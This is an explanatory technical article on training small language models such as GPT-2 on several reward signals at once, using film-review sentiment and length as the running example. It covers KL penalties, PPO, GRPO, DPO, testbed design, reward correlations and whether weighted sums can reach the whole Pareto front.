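# Multi-objective reward optimisation and trade-offs in small-model alignment experiments

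## Training a language model on more than one reward

Multi-objective reward optimisation means training a language model on several reward signals at once. In a typical small experiment, GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, receives the first words of a film review from IMDb and writes a continuation. One program scores how positive the text sounds and another scores how long it is. Training then adjusts the model to raise both scores. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, ran this experiment on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The task is a simplified version of a problem that developers of assistants face. They want answers that are informative but concise, or helpful but harmless, and improving one quality can damage the other.

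### Policy, reward and reference model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x.

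A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to a response. The sentiment reward comes from a second, smaller network trained to distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. In Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a tutorial for the company's open-source training library TRL, this classifier gives "this movie was really good!!" a score of 2.56 and the same sentence with "bad" a score of −2.73. The length reward is computed by counting, without a network. Both are proxy rewards, which stand in for what the designer wants, presumably a good review. A policy can raise either one without writing a good review, and rambling, for example, raises the length reward.

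Training a model only to maximise a reward tends to make its text much worse. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained models to continue film reviews positively, with and without a safeguard against this. Without the safeguard, the sentiment reward rose easily, but so did perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under an ordinary language model.

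The safeguard has two parts. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before reward training. The KL penalty charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from that copy. For a single response the charge is β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where β sets the strength. With β at 0.2, a response that the policy has made ten times as probable as it was under the reference model costs 0.2 × 2.3, or about 0.46 points of reward. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the training objective becomes

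maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's responses to them.

Besides keeping the grammar intact, the penalty has other uses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, point out that it preserves some randomness in the output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward function gives sensible scores. It was also part of the task in their experiments, because they asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. So a run with only one reward already involves a trade-off between that reward and closeness to the reference model, and a second reward function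 adds another trade-off.

### Three ways to train the policy

Ordinary neural-network training would require differentiating the reward with respect to the model's parameters, which can't be done directly because a response consists of discrete tokens. The methods below get around this in different ways.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) alternates between collecting text and learning from it. The policy writes a batch of responses and the reward function scores them. A value model, often just an extra output layer on the policy, predicts at each token the reward still to come. The advantage is the difference between the reward the response received and the value model's prediction. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. PPO goes over the same batch several times, which could change the policy too much, so it clips the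 update. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, commonly 20 per cent, moving it further in the favoured direction does not improve the training objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty.

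*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train on mathematics problems without a value model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four continuations of one review score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The KL penalty is added directly to the training loss instead of being subtracted from the reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO saves the memory a separate value model would use, but researchers often run it with far more samples per prompt.

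Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. It needs no sampling during training and no separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with the reference model as the baseline, and the update is strongest for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO uses the known best solution to the KL-penalised objective to pursue that objective without reinforcement learning. In the film-review task, a sentiment classifier can mark the better response. With an added length reward, one continuation may be more positive while the other is longer, so somebody has to decide which counts as better before training starts.

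### Comparing outcomes with several rewards

PPO and GRPO both update the policy using an advantage that is a single number, but with N reward functions each response has a reward vector, R(x, y) = (R₁, …, R_N). Pareto dominance ranks some pairs of vectors, but not all. One policy dominates another if its average reward is at least as high on every reward function and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates, so raising one reward from a point on the front means lowering another.

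Scalarisation is the usual way to combine rewards into a single number, most often through a weighted sum. The weights form a preference vector, which *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a list of non-negative numbers, one per reward, that add up to one. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Sentiment | Length | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
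|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| C | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 1.24 |

B dominates C, so C never scores higher than B under any positive weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other, and A scores higher under equal weights while B scores higher when the weights lean towards length. A weighted sum therefore allows ordinary single-reward training, but only after someone decides how much positivity a given amount of length is worth. He and colleagues object that the usual training procedure fixes this trade-off once for everybody, when users of the same model may want quite different balances.

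Actual results can show dominance too. He and Maghsudi compared a fixed weighted sum with PAMA, their own method, which recalculates the weights during training. On test prompts, the weighted-sum policy averaged 1.62 for sentiment and 1.23 for length, while PAMA's averaged 2.32 and 1.42. PAMA's outcome dominates the other, so the weighted-sum run had stopped well short of the front. Both of its scores could have risen together, so its low sentiment score was not the result of a trade-off with length. In experiments of this kind, a run that has merely optimised badly can look like a conflict between rewards.

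The two averages do not show how far each policy moved from its reference model, and a policy that moves further can often score higher on every reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that, with a single reward, a slightly higher score at a much higher KL divergence is not necessarily an improvement. If closeness to the reference model counts as a third objective, a policy that dominates another on sentiment and length may not be the better one overall.

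### How film reviews became a standard exercise

The exercise derives from 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from books (the BookCorpus collection) rather than film reviews. They trained it to write positive, happy continuations in one task and vividly descriptive ones in another, with a single reward for each task. For each style, human labellers chose the best of four continuations about 5,000 times, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88 per cent of the time for sentiment and 86 per cent for descriptiveness.

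The same account describes an accident in which a code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which the labellers had been told to rate lowest. The text remained fluent throughout, so its fluency was no evidence that the reward had the correct sign.

A preliminary test in the same paper is a closer precursor to today's small experiments. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews and trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 five times with different random seeds. Since they knew the reward function, they could estimate the highest reward attainable at a given KL divergence and compare their policies with it. The policies still fell clearly short after two million training continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.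 Their released code worked only with this small model.

Open-source libraries then made the test repeatable on one graphics card. The TRL tutorial notebook switched to IMDb reviews and an IMDb classifier and took most of its other settings from Ziegler and colleagues. On a small sample of prompts, its average sentiment score rose from 0.16 to 1.69. Hugging Face's later TRL documentation, *Sentiment Tuning Examples*, still lists the notebook. trlX includes a positive-sentiment task with an IMDb classifier among its examples, and Ramamurthy and colleagues made review continuation part of a benchmark for reinforcement learning on language. Rafailov and colleagues used the sentiment task as the controlled test of DPO. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) used it to examine what PPO changes inside GPT-2, after training had raised average sentiment on held-out prompts from 0.27 to 0.80.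 He and Maghsudi, whose code builds on TRL, used the length reward alongside the sentiment reward.

### Why researchers use small models

An obvious reason to use small models is that they train quickly. Hugging Face reports that the tutorial run takes about two hours on one V100, a data-centre graphics card. *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a Weights & Biases log of the same experiment, gives about the same time on a P6000. Using several rewards multiplies the number of runs, because a fixed weighted sum needs a newly trained model for every preference vector. Comparing three such methods at nine settings of the weights, with five seeds each, takes 135 runs. At two hours per run, that is 270 hours, or a little over eleven days on a single card. Most university groups could not run the same comparison with a model that takes a week to train.

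Repeating runs matters because reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from one run to the next. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In their experiments with human labellers, they gave no error bars on the main comparisons because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs. For their 125-million-parameter model, He and Maghsudi used eight seeds, but for their 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models they used only one, citing the amount of computation required.

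Small experiments also make it easy to use rewards that the researcher knows exactly. When a classifier defines success, anyone can compute the true reward of any response. This let Rafailov and colleagues plot reward against KL divergence across 22 training runs, scoring each policy every 100 steps. They had no such function for summaries and dialogue, so they used GPT-4 as a judge. Its verdicts varied with the wording of its instructions, and under the simpler prompt it favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Exact rewards can be used with models of any size, but they suit the simple tasks that small models can manage.

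A film-review experiment can measure precisely how well a method raises a classifier's score, but it gives much less evidence about whether people would like the result. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their classifier-trained policy with one trained on human choices, labellers preferred the one trained on human choices in 77 per cent of cases.

In He and Maghsudi's experiments, the weighted sum slowly increased both rewards, length and sentiment, at 125 million parameters. At 1.5 billion, it increased length but did little for the other reward, which was now humour. Model size may explain the difference, but so could the change of reward, the switch from film-review prompts to assistant dialogues, or the use of a single seed. It is therefore unclear which trade-offs measured on a small model with simple rewards would also appear in models tens or hundreds of times larger, and which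 are specific to the small model or its rewards.

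## How small experiments are set up

A testbed is a fixed combination of prompts, base model and reward functions on which researchers compare training methods. Researchers also set the maximum response length, how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, and the number of runs. Any of these choices can create a trade-off, hide one or make it impossible to measure, so two experiments that both use film reviews and GPT-2 may not be comparable.

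### Three film-review testbeds

The table compares the film-review task in GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark by Ramamurthy and colleagues, with Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on DPO and He and Maghsudi's experiments on PAMA.

| | GRUE | DPO experiment | PAMA experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Up to 64 tokens of a review | First 2 to 8 tokens | Length not given |
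| Base model | Smallest GPT-2 | GPT-2 large, tuned on reviews | Smallest GPT-2 |
| Reward | Classifier score from 0 to 1 | Pairs ranked by a classifier | Classifier logit, and clipped length |
| Response length | 48 tokens | Not given | Not given |
| KL control | Targets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, or no penalty | β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, targets from 3 to 12 for PPO | Not given |
| Runs | 5 seeds per setting | 22 across all methods | 8 seeds |

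In GRUE, the policy must continue a review positively even if the opening is negative. It draws each token from the 50 most probable. DistilBERT, a compact text classifier that Ramamurthy and colleagues trained on IMDb's sentiment labels, then scores the result. They used 25,000 reviews for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. The policy is GPT-2, which the paper lists at 117 million parameters, though other papers count the same model at 124 or 125 million.

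The DPO experiment has more stages, because DPO learns from pairs. Rafailov and colleagues first trained GPT-2 large on IMDb reviews by ordinary next-token prediction, and used the tuned model as the reference model. It generated four continuations for each of 25,000 prefixes. A separate, larger sentiment classifier ranked the four, which gives six pairs per prefix, or 150,000 in all. They trained the DPO policy directly on these pairs. For PPO, they first fitted a reward model to the same pairs, and they also ran a version that used the classifier's scores as its reward. They call this classifier the "ground truth" and also used it to score the finished policies.

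In the resulting plot of reward against KL divergence, a good method produces points with high reward at low divergence. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL value, higher even than the version of PPO that used the true scores, so errors in PPO's learned reward model can't fully explain DPO's lead. Each run of a given method used a different KL setting (or, for one baseline, a different seed), so the plot covers a wide range of divergences but provides little evidence of how much repeated runs would vary.

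Other researchers have reused the film-review sentiment task. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose about 100 new training losses and selected among them by their results on dialogue. They then tested the selected losses on tasks they had not used for selection, including film-review sentiment.

Of the three testbeds, only He and Maghsudi's has two explicit reward functions. They trained the published GPT-2, without first tuning it on reviews, for one pass through the data in batches of 128.

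### Prompts, base models and length limits

A prompt of two to eight tokens, such as "I watched this film", does not reveal the reviewer's opinion. A 64-token prompt often does, and a policy that continues a complaint with praise may gain sentiment reward but produce less coherent text. Longer prompts can therefore introduce a conflict between positivity and coherence that has little to do with the training method.

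The base model determines both what the policy can write at the start and what the KL penalty pulls it back towards. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested the effect by training GPT-2 on positive reviews before applying PPO. The initial training alone raised average sentiment from 0.489 to 0.539, and PPO then raised it to 0.626. PPO from the original model reached 0.602. The choice of base model mattered more in a GRUE task where the model must write a sentence containing a given set of words. The untuned model was poor at this, and policies held close to it learned to repeat parts of the input.

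A base model can also be too weak for the experiment. Rafailov and colleagues switched to GPT-2 large and a larger classifier because the default models wrote low-quality text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. GRUE and the PAMA experiment both use the smallest GPT-2 and a DistilBERT classifier, so their results may partly reflect the limits of these models.

Length can be an objective only if the length limits allow it to vary. GRUE sets both the minimum length and the maximum number of new tokens to 48. A reward for the number of tokens would be almost constant under these settings, so training on it would achieve nothing. An experiment with a length reward needs a limit high enough for the policy to reach the lengths that the reward favours.

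### KL strength and the number of runs

In GRUE, Ramamurthy and colleagues varied β, the weight on the KL penalty, during training. They set a target for the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, and the software raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below. With their usual settings, β could change by at most 4 per cent per update. The table gives their PPO results for different targets.

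| KL target | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

The policies trained without a penalty wrote phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the prompt. Human raters agreed that these texts were more positive than those from PPO with the penalty (an average of 4.36 against 3.58), but rated them less coherent (3.16 against 3.46).

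KL figures from different papers can use different units. Rafailov and colleagues sum the divergence over all tokens in a response, while the formula in GRUE applies to one token at a time. If GRUE's target of 0.1 is an average per token, it amounts to about 4.8 over a 48-token continuation, within the range of 3 to 12 that Rafailov and colleagues set for PPO. Targets that appear to differ by a factor of thirty or more may therefore allow similar amounts of change.

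A researcher cannot simply copy the penalty strength β from a single-reward experiment to one with several rewards. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that in the best policy for a weighted sum, each reward's influence depends on its weight divided by β. If β is 0.2 and two rewards each have a weight of 0.5, each has only the influence it would have in a single-reward run with β at 0.4. A policy trained on both rewards may then score lower on each than the policy trained on that reward alone, partly because the penalty is in effect twice as strong.

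An experiment needs more repeats to detect a smaller difference. In GRUE, raising the KL target from 0.05 to 0.1 increased average sentiment by 0.008, while the standard deviation across five seeds was 0.022 at a target of 0.05 and 0.012 at 0.1. Five runs are too few to establish a difference that small, but they are plenty to show the effect of removing the KL penalty, which raised sentiment by more than 0.2.

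### Designing the sentiment and length rewards

A sentiment classifier can supply a reward as a logit or as a probability. The logit, z, is the classifier's raw output and has no upper or lower limit. The probability, in the simplest case 1/(1 + e^(−z)), lies between 0 and 1. Raising z from 2 to 4 doubles the logit reward but raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98. A policy trained on the logit can therefore keep increasing its reward by making clearly positive text more emphatic, whereas a policy trained on the probability has little to gain once the probability is near 1. GRUE reports sentiment on the 0 to 1 scale, and He and Maghsudi used the logit.

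He and Maghsudi's length reward for the small GPT-2 is clip(l/140, 0.5, 1.5), which divides the response length l by 140 and limits the result to between 0.5 and 1.5. For the experiments on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, they changed the limits to 0 and about 29.3.

| Length l | Reward at 125M | Reward at 1.5B and 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 140 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
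| 210 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 1,400 | 1.50 | 10.00 |

With the small model, the length reward is flat below 70 and above 210, so it can't push the policy toward longer responses until some in a batch happen to exceed 70. Above 210, extra length adds no reward, and further training can concentrate on sentiment. The PAMA policy's average length reward of 1.42 was already near the ceiling. In the larger experiments the ceiling is almost twenty times higher, so the reward keeps increasing with length far beyond 210. The length objective therefore changed along with the model size, which is another reason not to attribute differences between these experiments to size alone.

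He and Maghsudi describe l as the length of the response string but do not say whether it is measured in characters or tokens. If l counts characters, the range from 70 to 210 is about 17 to 52 tokens, at roughly four characters per token in English, and a continuation as short as GRUE's would nearly reach the maximum. If l counts tokens, a response would have to be more than four times as long as GRUE's to reach the maximum. Anyone repeating the experiment would first have to determine which unit applies.

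The sentiment and length rewards also differ in scale. In Hugging Face's tutorial, replacing "good" with "bad" changed the sentiment logit by 5.29, while the clipped length reward can vary by at most 1. With equal weights, that one-word change would affect the total reward over five times as much as going from the shortest response to the longest.

He and Maghsudi's film-review experiment rewards reviews for being positive and long. These goals are compatible because a longer review has more room for praise, so the experiment mainly tests whether a method can raise both rewards together. The KL penalty introduces some competition because divergence adds up over tokens. If the policy departs from the reference model equally at every token, a response twice as long incurs twice the penalty. Other pairs of goals, such as "positive and concise", may be harder to satisfy, and "accurate and short"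 can conflict when a correct answer needs several steps of explanation.

### Rewards for other qualities

Researchers use the same kinds of testbed with other rewards. Some of these rewards are learned, meaning that a neural network trained on labelled examples or human choices predicts the score. Others are rules that a short program can apply.

| Reward | How the score arises | Type |
|---|---|---|
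| Sentiment | Classifier's score for "positive" | Learned |
| Humour | Classifier's score for "humorous" | Learned |
| Harmlessness | Model trained on people's choices between responses | Learned |
| Helpfulness | Model trained on people's choices between responses | Learned |
| Faithfulness of a summary | Detector of claims that the source does not support | Learned |
| Length | Count of characters or tokens | Rule |
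| Output format | Check against a required pattern | Rule |
| Correct answer | Comparison with a known solution | Rule |

A format rule might give 1 point if the response ends with a number in a specified place and 0 otherwise. A correct-answer rule then extracts that number and compares it with the solution. These two rewards are linked, because the program may be unable to find a correct answer in a badly formatted response. Rules score a given response the same way every time and anyone can inspect them, but they measure only what the program checks. Learned rewards can cover qualities that nobody knows how to write as a rule, but they make errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

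A learned reward may include preferences that its name does not suggest. According to Lee and colleagues, the humour classifier they used scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations. In their 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, He and Maghsudi paired the same classifier with the length reward. Unlike sentiment and length, humour and length may well conflict, which could help explain why the weighted sum did poorly on humour.

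### Testing whether two rewards conflict

Researchers can check whether two reward functions conflict before they compare any training methods. The test that needs the least compute involves no training. The reference model writes several responses to each prompt, both functions score them, and the researcher checks whether responses that score high on one tend to score low on the other. Spearman correlation is convenient because it compares rankings, so differences in scale do not affect it. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Another measure is the share of response pairs that both functions put in the same order, with 50 per cent expected by chance.

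Lee and colleagues introduced MAESTRO, a method for training one model to follow many preference vectors. Before reward training, they applied both measures to responses from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, which helped explain why MAESTRO's results differed between tasks.

| Rewards | Prompts | Pairs in same order | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF (assistant dialogues) | 26.0% | −0.65 |
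| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails (safety questions) | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.6% | −0.19 |

The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers disagree on roughly three pairs in four. The two summarisation rewards are nearly independent, with a slight tendency to disagree.

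There is a mathematical reason to expect these correlations to predict what training does. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best policy for a reward r with a KL penalty. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If training uses only R₁, and t stands for 1/β, then for any given prompt

dE[R₂]/dt = Cov(R₁, R₂),

where the average and the covariance are both taken over the policy's responses. When the penalty is strong, t is small and the policy is still close to the reference model, so the covariance is about the same as in the reference samples. If it is negative, raising R₁ lowers R₂ from the start, and if it is zero, R₂ initially stays where it was.

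In an idealised case, the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution over the reference model's responses, with correlation ρ, and each is measured in standard deviations. At a fixed KL divergence, a policy that weights them equally can achieve, on each reward, √((1 + ρ)/2) of the gain from training on that reward alone. This fraction is 42 per cent at a correlation of −0.65, 64 per cent at −0.19 and 71 per cent at zero. The trade-off is much milder when the rewards are independent, but a limit on KL divergence still prevents the policy from achieving the full gain on both.

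Lee and colleagues conclude that there is little trade-off between their summarisation rewards. Many of the preference vectors they tried on this task produced outcomes that were dominated by others. They then switched to a different summary scorer, also nearly independent of faithfulness. This time MAESTRO produced nearly identical responses for every preference vector, and even policies trained separately for each vector differed only slightly. Independence doesn't fully explain that result. Training on either reward alone should raise that reward and leave the other roughly unchanged, so the two resulting policies should score differently. Perhaps training barely raised one of the rewards.

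The correlation test has other limitations. Mixing responses to different prompts can mislead, because a difficult prompt may lower both scores and make conflicting rewards look compatible. Reference samples may also contain few examples of what the policy will write later, and the relationship between the rewards can change as the policy moves away from the reference model. The test also measures conflict between two scorers, which may differ from conflict between the qualities they are meant to measure. On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues found that one harmlessness scorer rewarded refusals to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt, while another penalised them.

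A more direct test of whether two rewards conflict is to train one policy on each reward alone and record both scores throughout. If the score a policy wasn't trained on falls, the rewards conflict under those conditions, and if it rises, they support each other. The policies should be compared at similar KL divergences, since a policy that has moved further may have changed more on every measure. Ramamurthy and colleagues followed this design in several GRUE tasks. For the sentence-writing task, they used each of six measures of similarity to human-written text as the reward in a separate experiment, and reported all the measures for every policy.

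Single-reward training with five seeds for each of two rewards takes only ten runs, and the results also provide a benchmark for methods that train on both. If a joint policy scores well below the single-reward policies on both measures, even though neither reward fell when the other rose, the likely cause is poor optimisation or too strong a KL penalty. He and Maghsudi compared three methods for training on sentiment and length together. Without single-reward runs, readers can't tell how close the best method came to the highest scores GPT-2 could have reached on each reward.

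## Weighted sums of rewards and the trade-off curve

When a policy can choose among only a few responses, a researcher can use a short calculation, instead of training, to find the highest rewards it can reach. The calculation extends Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty from one reward to a weighted sum of rewards. It lets the researcher distinguish trade-offs caused by the rewards from those caused by the penalty. It is also relevant to the common objection that weighted sums cannot reach some good compromises.

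### The best policy for a weighted sum

Fix a prompt and write the weighted reward of a response as r_w(y) = w₁r₁(y) + … + w_N r_N(y). Training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r_w(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all possible responses and the probabilities must add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard way of handling such a condition. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so every response has to satisfy

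r_w(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r_w(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r_w(y)/β) over all responses. The objective is strictly concave, meaning that it has a single peak, so no other policy does equally well.

The factor π_ref(y) is the response's starting probability under the reference model. If this is zero, the best policy also gives the response zero probability, however high its reward. With β at 0.5, a response that starts at one in a billion needs about 10 points more weighted reward than a common response to become equally likely.

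The rewards change a response's probability through the exponential factor. Raising a response's weighted reward by β multiplies its probability by about 2.7 relative to the others, and halving β squares the exponential factor. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, each reward contributes its own factor exp(w_i r_i(y)/β), which is why some methods can combine separately trained policies by multiplying their probabilities.

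Z only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. It cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to a reward changes nothing. Multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁵ continuations of 48 tokens, so training can only approximate the best policy from samples.

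### Four reviews and two rewards

Suppose a model can write only four reviews. The sentiment reward is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, the length reward is 1 for a long review and 0 for a short one, and β is 0.5. The last three columns show the best policy for three choices of weights on sentiment and length.

| | Reference model | Weights 1 and 0 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0 and 1 |
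|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short positive | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Long positive | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Short negative | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Long negative | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| **Average sentiment** | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| **Average length reward** | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| **KL divergence** | 0 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

With equal weights, the long positive review has a weighted reward of 1. Its boost is exp(1/0.5), or 7.39, which turns its reference probability of 0.1 into 0.739. The short positive and long negative reviews each have a weighted reward of 0.5 and a boost of 2.72, which gives 0.815 and 0.544. The short negative review stays at 0.4. Dividing these four numbers by their sum, 2.498, gives the probabilities in the table.

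The three trained policies trace out a trade-off curve, with average scores on the two goals of 0.83 and 0.26, 0.62 and 0.51, and 0.36 and 0.76. The curve comes from the KL penalty and not from a conflict between the goals, since the long positive review earns the full score on both. The reference model writes that review only a tenth of the time, and with β at 0.5 the penalty keeps the trained policies from writing it much more often. With equal weights, lowering β to 0.25 raises the averages to 0.80 and 0.73, and lowering it to 0.1 raises them to 0.99 and 0.98. As β approaches zero, the probability of the long positive review approaches one whenever both weights are positive, and the trade-off vanishes.

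The correlation between the two rewards in the reference samples would have been slightly misleading here. It is about −0.09, and training on sentiment alone lowers the length reward a little, from 0.30 to 0.26, but this reflects which reviews the model happened to generate at the start.

Splitting the weight between two rewards effectively strengthens the KL penalty. Lowering β to about 0.37 raises the equally weighted policy's divergence to 0.39, matching the sentiment-only policy, and its averages to 0.69 and 0.59.

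If one weight is exactly zero, shrinking the penalty toward zero does not lead to the ideal outcome. With all the weight on sentiment, the policy ends up writing only positive reviews but still writes three short ones for every long one, as the reference model did, so it averages 1 on sentiment and 0.25 on length. Researchers call this outcome weakly Pareto-optimal because no policy beats it on every reward at once, although always writing long positive reviews matches it on sentiment and beats it on length.

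### Rewards that no response can satisfy together

If the sentiment reward is replaced with a brevity reward that gives 1 to short reviews and 0 to long ones, every review earns exactly one of the two points. The two average rewards then always add up to 1, so raising the length reward lowers the brevity reward by the same amount. Reducing β does not change this trade-off. With equal weights, every review has a weighted reward of 0.5, so the best policy at any β is the reference model, which writes 30 per cent long reviews.

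*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that, in general, a policy trained with one set of weights concentrates on the response that is best under those weights as the penalty shrinks. Someone who prefers other weights is worse off unless the same response is best under theirs. The long positive review is best for every pair of positive weights, so nobody is worse off in that example. If the two rewards are for length and brevity, a policy trained for one user may be the worst policy for another.

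Most pairs of real rewards probably fall between these extremes, because some prompts allow a response that satisfies both rewards and others do not. A researcher can investigate the cause of a trade-off by repeating a weighted-sum run at several values of β. If both averages rise towards the levels that single-reward runs reach as β falls, the penalty caused most of the trade-off. If one average still rises only when the other falls, the rewards probably conflict, although responses that satisfy both may instead be so rare under the reference model that training never samples one. Higher scores at a low β may also come from errors in a learned reward.

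### Can weighted sums reach the whole front?

Papers that propose alternatives to weighted sums often begin with a geometric objection. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts, and Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeat the point in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. A set of outcomes is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A non-convex front has a dent, and no weighted sum has its maximum there.

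Maximising a weighted sum of rewards can miss some Pareto-optimal actions, as an example in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers et al., 2014) shows. An agent has three actions with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. But if the weights sum to 1, the third action always has a weighted sum of 1, while the better of the other two has at least 1.5, so the agent never chooses the third action.

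If the agent may choose at random, it can flip a coin between the first two actions and get 1.5 on each reward on average. This dominates (1, 1), so the agent has no reason to choose the compromise that weighted sums missed.

The same reasoning proves in general that every point on the front maximises some weighted sum of the rewards with non-negative weights. Any two policies can be mixed into a third that follows the first with probability p and the second otherwise. For a language model, this mixture is also a probability distribution over responses, so it counts as a policy. Its average on each reward is p times the first policy's average plus (1 − p) times the second's, so as p goes from 0 to 1, its average rewards move along the straight line between those of the two policies. The set of achievable average rewards therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which means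 it is convex. Through any point on the front of a convex set, there is a line (with more rewards, a plane) that has the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to it gives the non-negative weights, and the point maximises the weighted sum with those weights.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning with a finite number of states and actions. It proves that, when any stochastic policy is allowed, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises the weighted sum of rewards for some choice of strictly positive weights. Allowing zero weights adds the weakly Pareto-optimal policies. *Panacea* (2024), which trains one language model for many preferences, proves that weighted sums recover the entire Pareto front when the set of outcomes is convex.

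The theorem still holds under a limit on KL divergence. The divergence of a mixture is never greater than the average of the two policies' divergences, so a mixture of two policies within the limit is also within it.

Lu and colleagues cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues for the claim that fixed weights fail, but the survey only partly supports it. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a full Pareto set is necessary only when policies must be deterministic and the user's goal is not a weighted sum. If policies may be stochastic, those found with weighted sums are enough, because mixing them produces every other point on the Pareto front.

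Lu and colleagues also argue that sampled text creates a highly non-linear, non-convex relationship between a model's parameters and its rewards. That may well make the best policy hard to find, but it does not make the front itself non-convex. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) point out that the KL-penalised problem is generally non-convex in the policy but becomes convex when restated in terms of how often the policy takes each action in each situation.

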